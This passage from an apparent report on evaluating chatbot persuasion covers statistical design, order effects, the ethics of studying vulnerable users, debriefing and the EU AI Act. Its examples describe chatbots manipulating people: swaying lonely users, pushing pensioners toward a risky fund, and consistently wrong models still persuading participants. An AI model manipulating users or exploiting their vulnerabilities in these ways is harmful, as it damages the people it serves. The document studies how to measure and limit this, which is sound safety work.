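The averages are identical and the medians nearly so, but the top 1% of changes is clearly different. Real changes of opinion fit a bell curve less neatly than these invented ones, because many people don't move at all and a few jump after misreading the scale the first time. The evaluator should therefore always report the same figures for the comparison arm. Some of the 15 people would have made a large jump even without the chatbot.

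Repeated sessions can help an evaluator identify people who are consistently easy to sway. In the example, the individual effects have a variance of 68.6 and ordinary fluctuation has a variance of 15² = 225, so with one conversation per person, real differences between people account for only 68.6 ÷ (68.6 + 225) = 23% of the variation in how far they move. If each person discusses five unrelated topics and the evaluator averages the results, the variance from fluctuation falls to 225 ÷ 5 = 45 and the share from real differences rises to 60%. This works only if the same people are easily swayed on every topic. The evaluator can check this by testing whether people who move a lot on the first two topics also move further than others on the rest.

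Earlier sessions may also change how people respond to later ones. When Jones and colleagues told participants the right answer after each conversation, a model that had always been helpful persuaded people 67% of the time in the final conversation, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded people 48% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to randomise the order of topics, and a study of companion apps should last long enough for a relationship to form. *Tailored to you* (2026) offers a possible template. Its participants asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days, and in one condition the chatbot remembered summaries of earlier sessions.

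### Vulnerable people and the law

Oversampling people who may be easy to manipulate means exposing more of them to manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues regard causing real harm in an experiment as indefensible, and they leave the study of techniques that exploit vulnerable populations to future work. This protects participants, but if evaluators always exclude vulnerable people, they will learn least about the users most likely to be harmed.

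Debriefing is necessary but may not undo the persuasion. Akbulut and colleagues' participants had to watch a video, read an explanation and pass a quiz. *Tailored to you* debriefed even participants who dropped out partway, and let people have their data permanently removed. Yet when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after debriefing them, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. A lasting effect may be acceptable when it changes someone's view of a transport policy, but it would not be if it left them believing that their friends can't be trusted.

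Evaluators can lower the risk by having the chatbot argue for something harmless or beneficial. For example, it could plead with a lonely person to take a walk before the next session. Her response could show how well emotional appeals work on her, without anyone urging her to stay online. Researchers could begin with people at low risk, set a stopping point in advance, and contact participants afterwards to see how they are. They also need to guard the data closely, because a file that links loneliness, beliefs about chatbots and successful arguments would help anyone who wanted to train a more manipulative model.

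The EU's AI Act gives evaluators a legal reason to look beyond the average. As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, Article 5 prohibits AI practices that exploit vulnerabilities and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The Act refers to vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Suppose a chatbot persuades users to move an average of 3.9% of their savings into a risky fund. That might not seem like significant harm, but the average could include pensioners who moved 40%. Evaluators would have to report pensioners' results separately to find out.

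The Act's list does not include loneliness or a tendency to see minds in chatbots, although it might cover an isolated pensioner because of her age. An evaluator who recorded only age, disability and income could check the groups the Act names and still miss people a chatbot sways because they think it cares about them.
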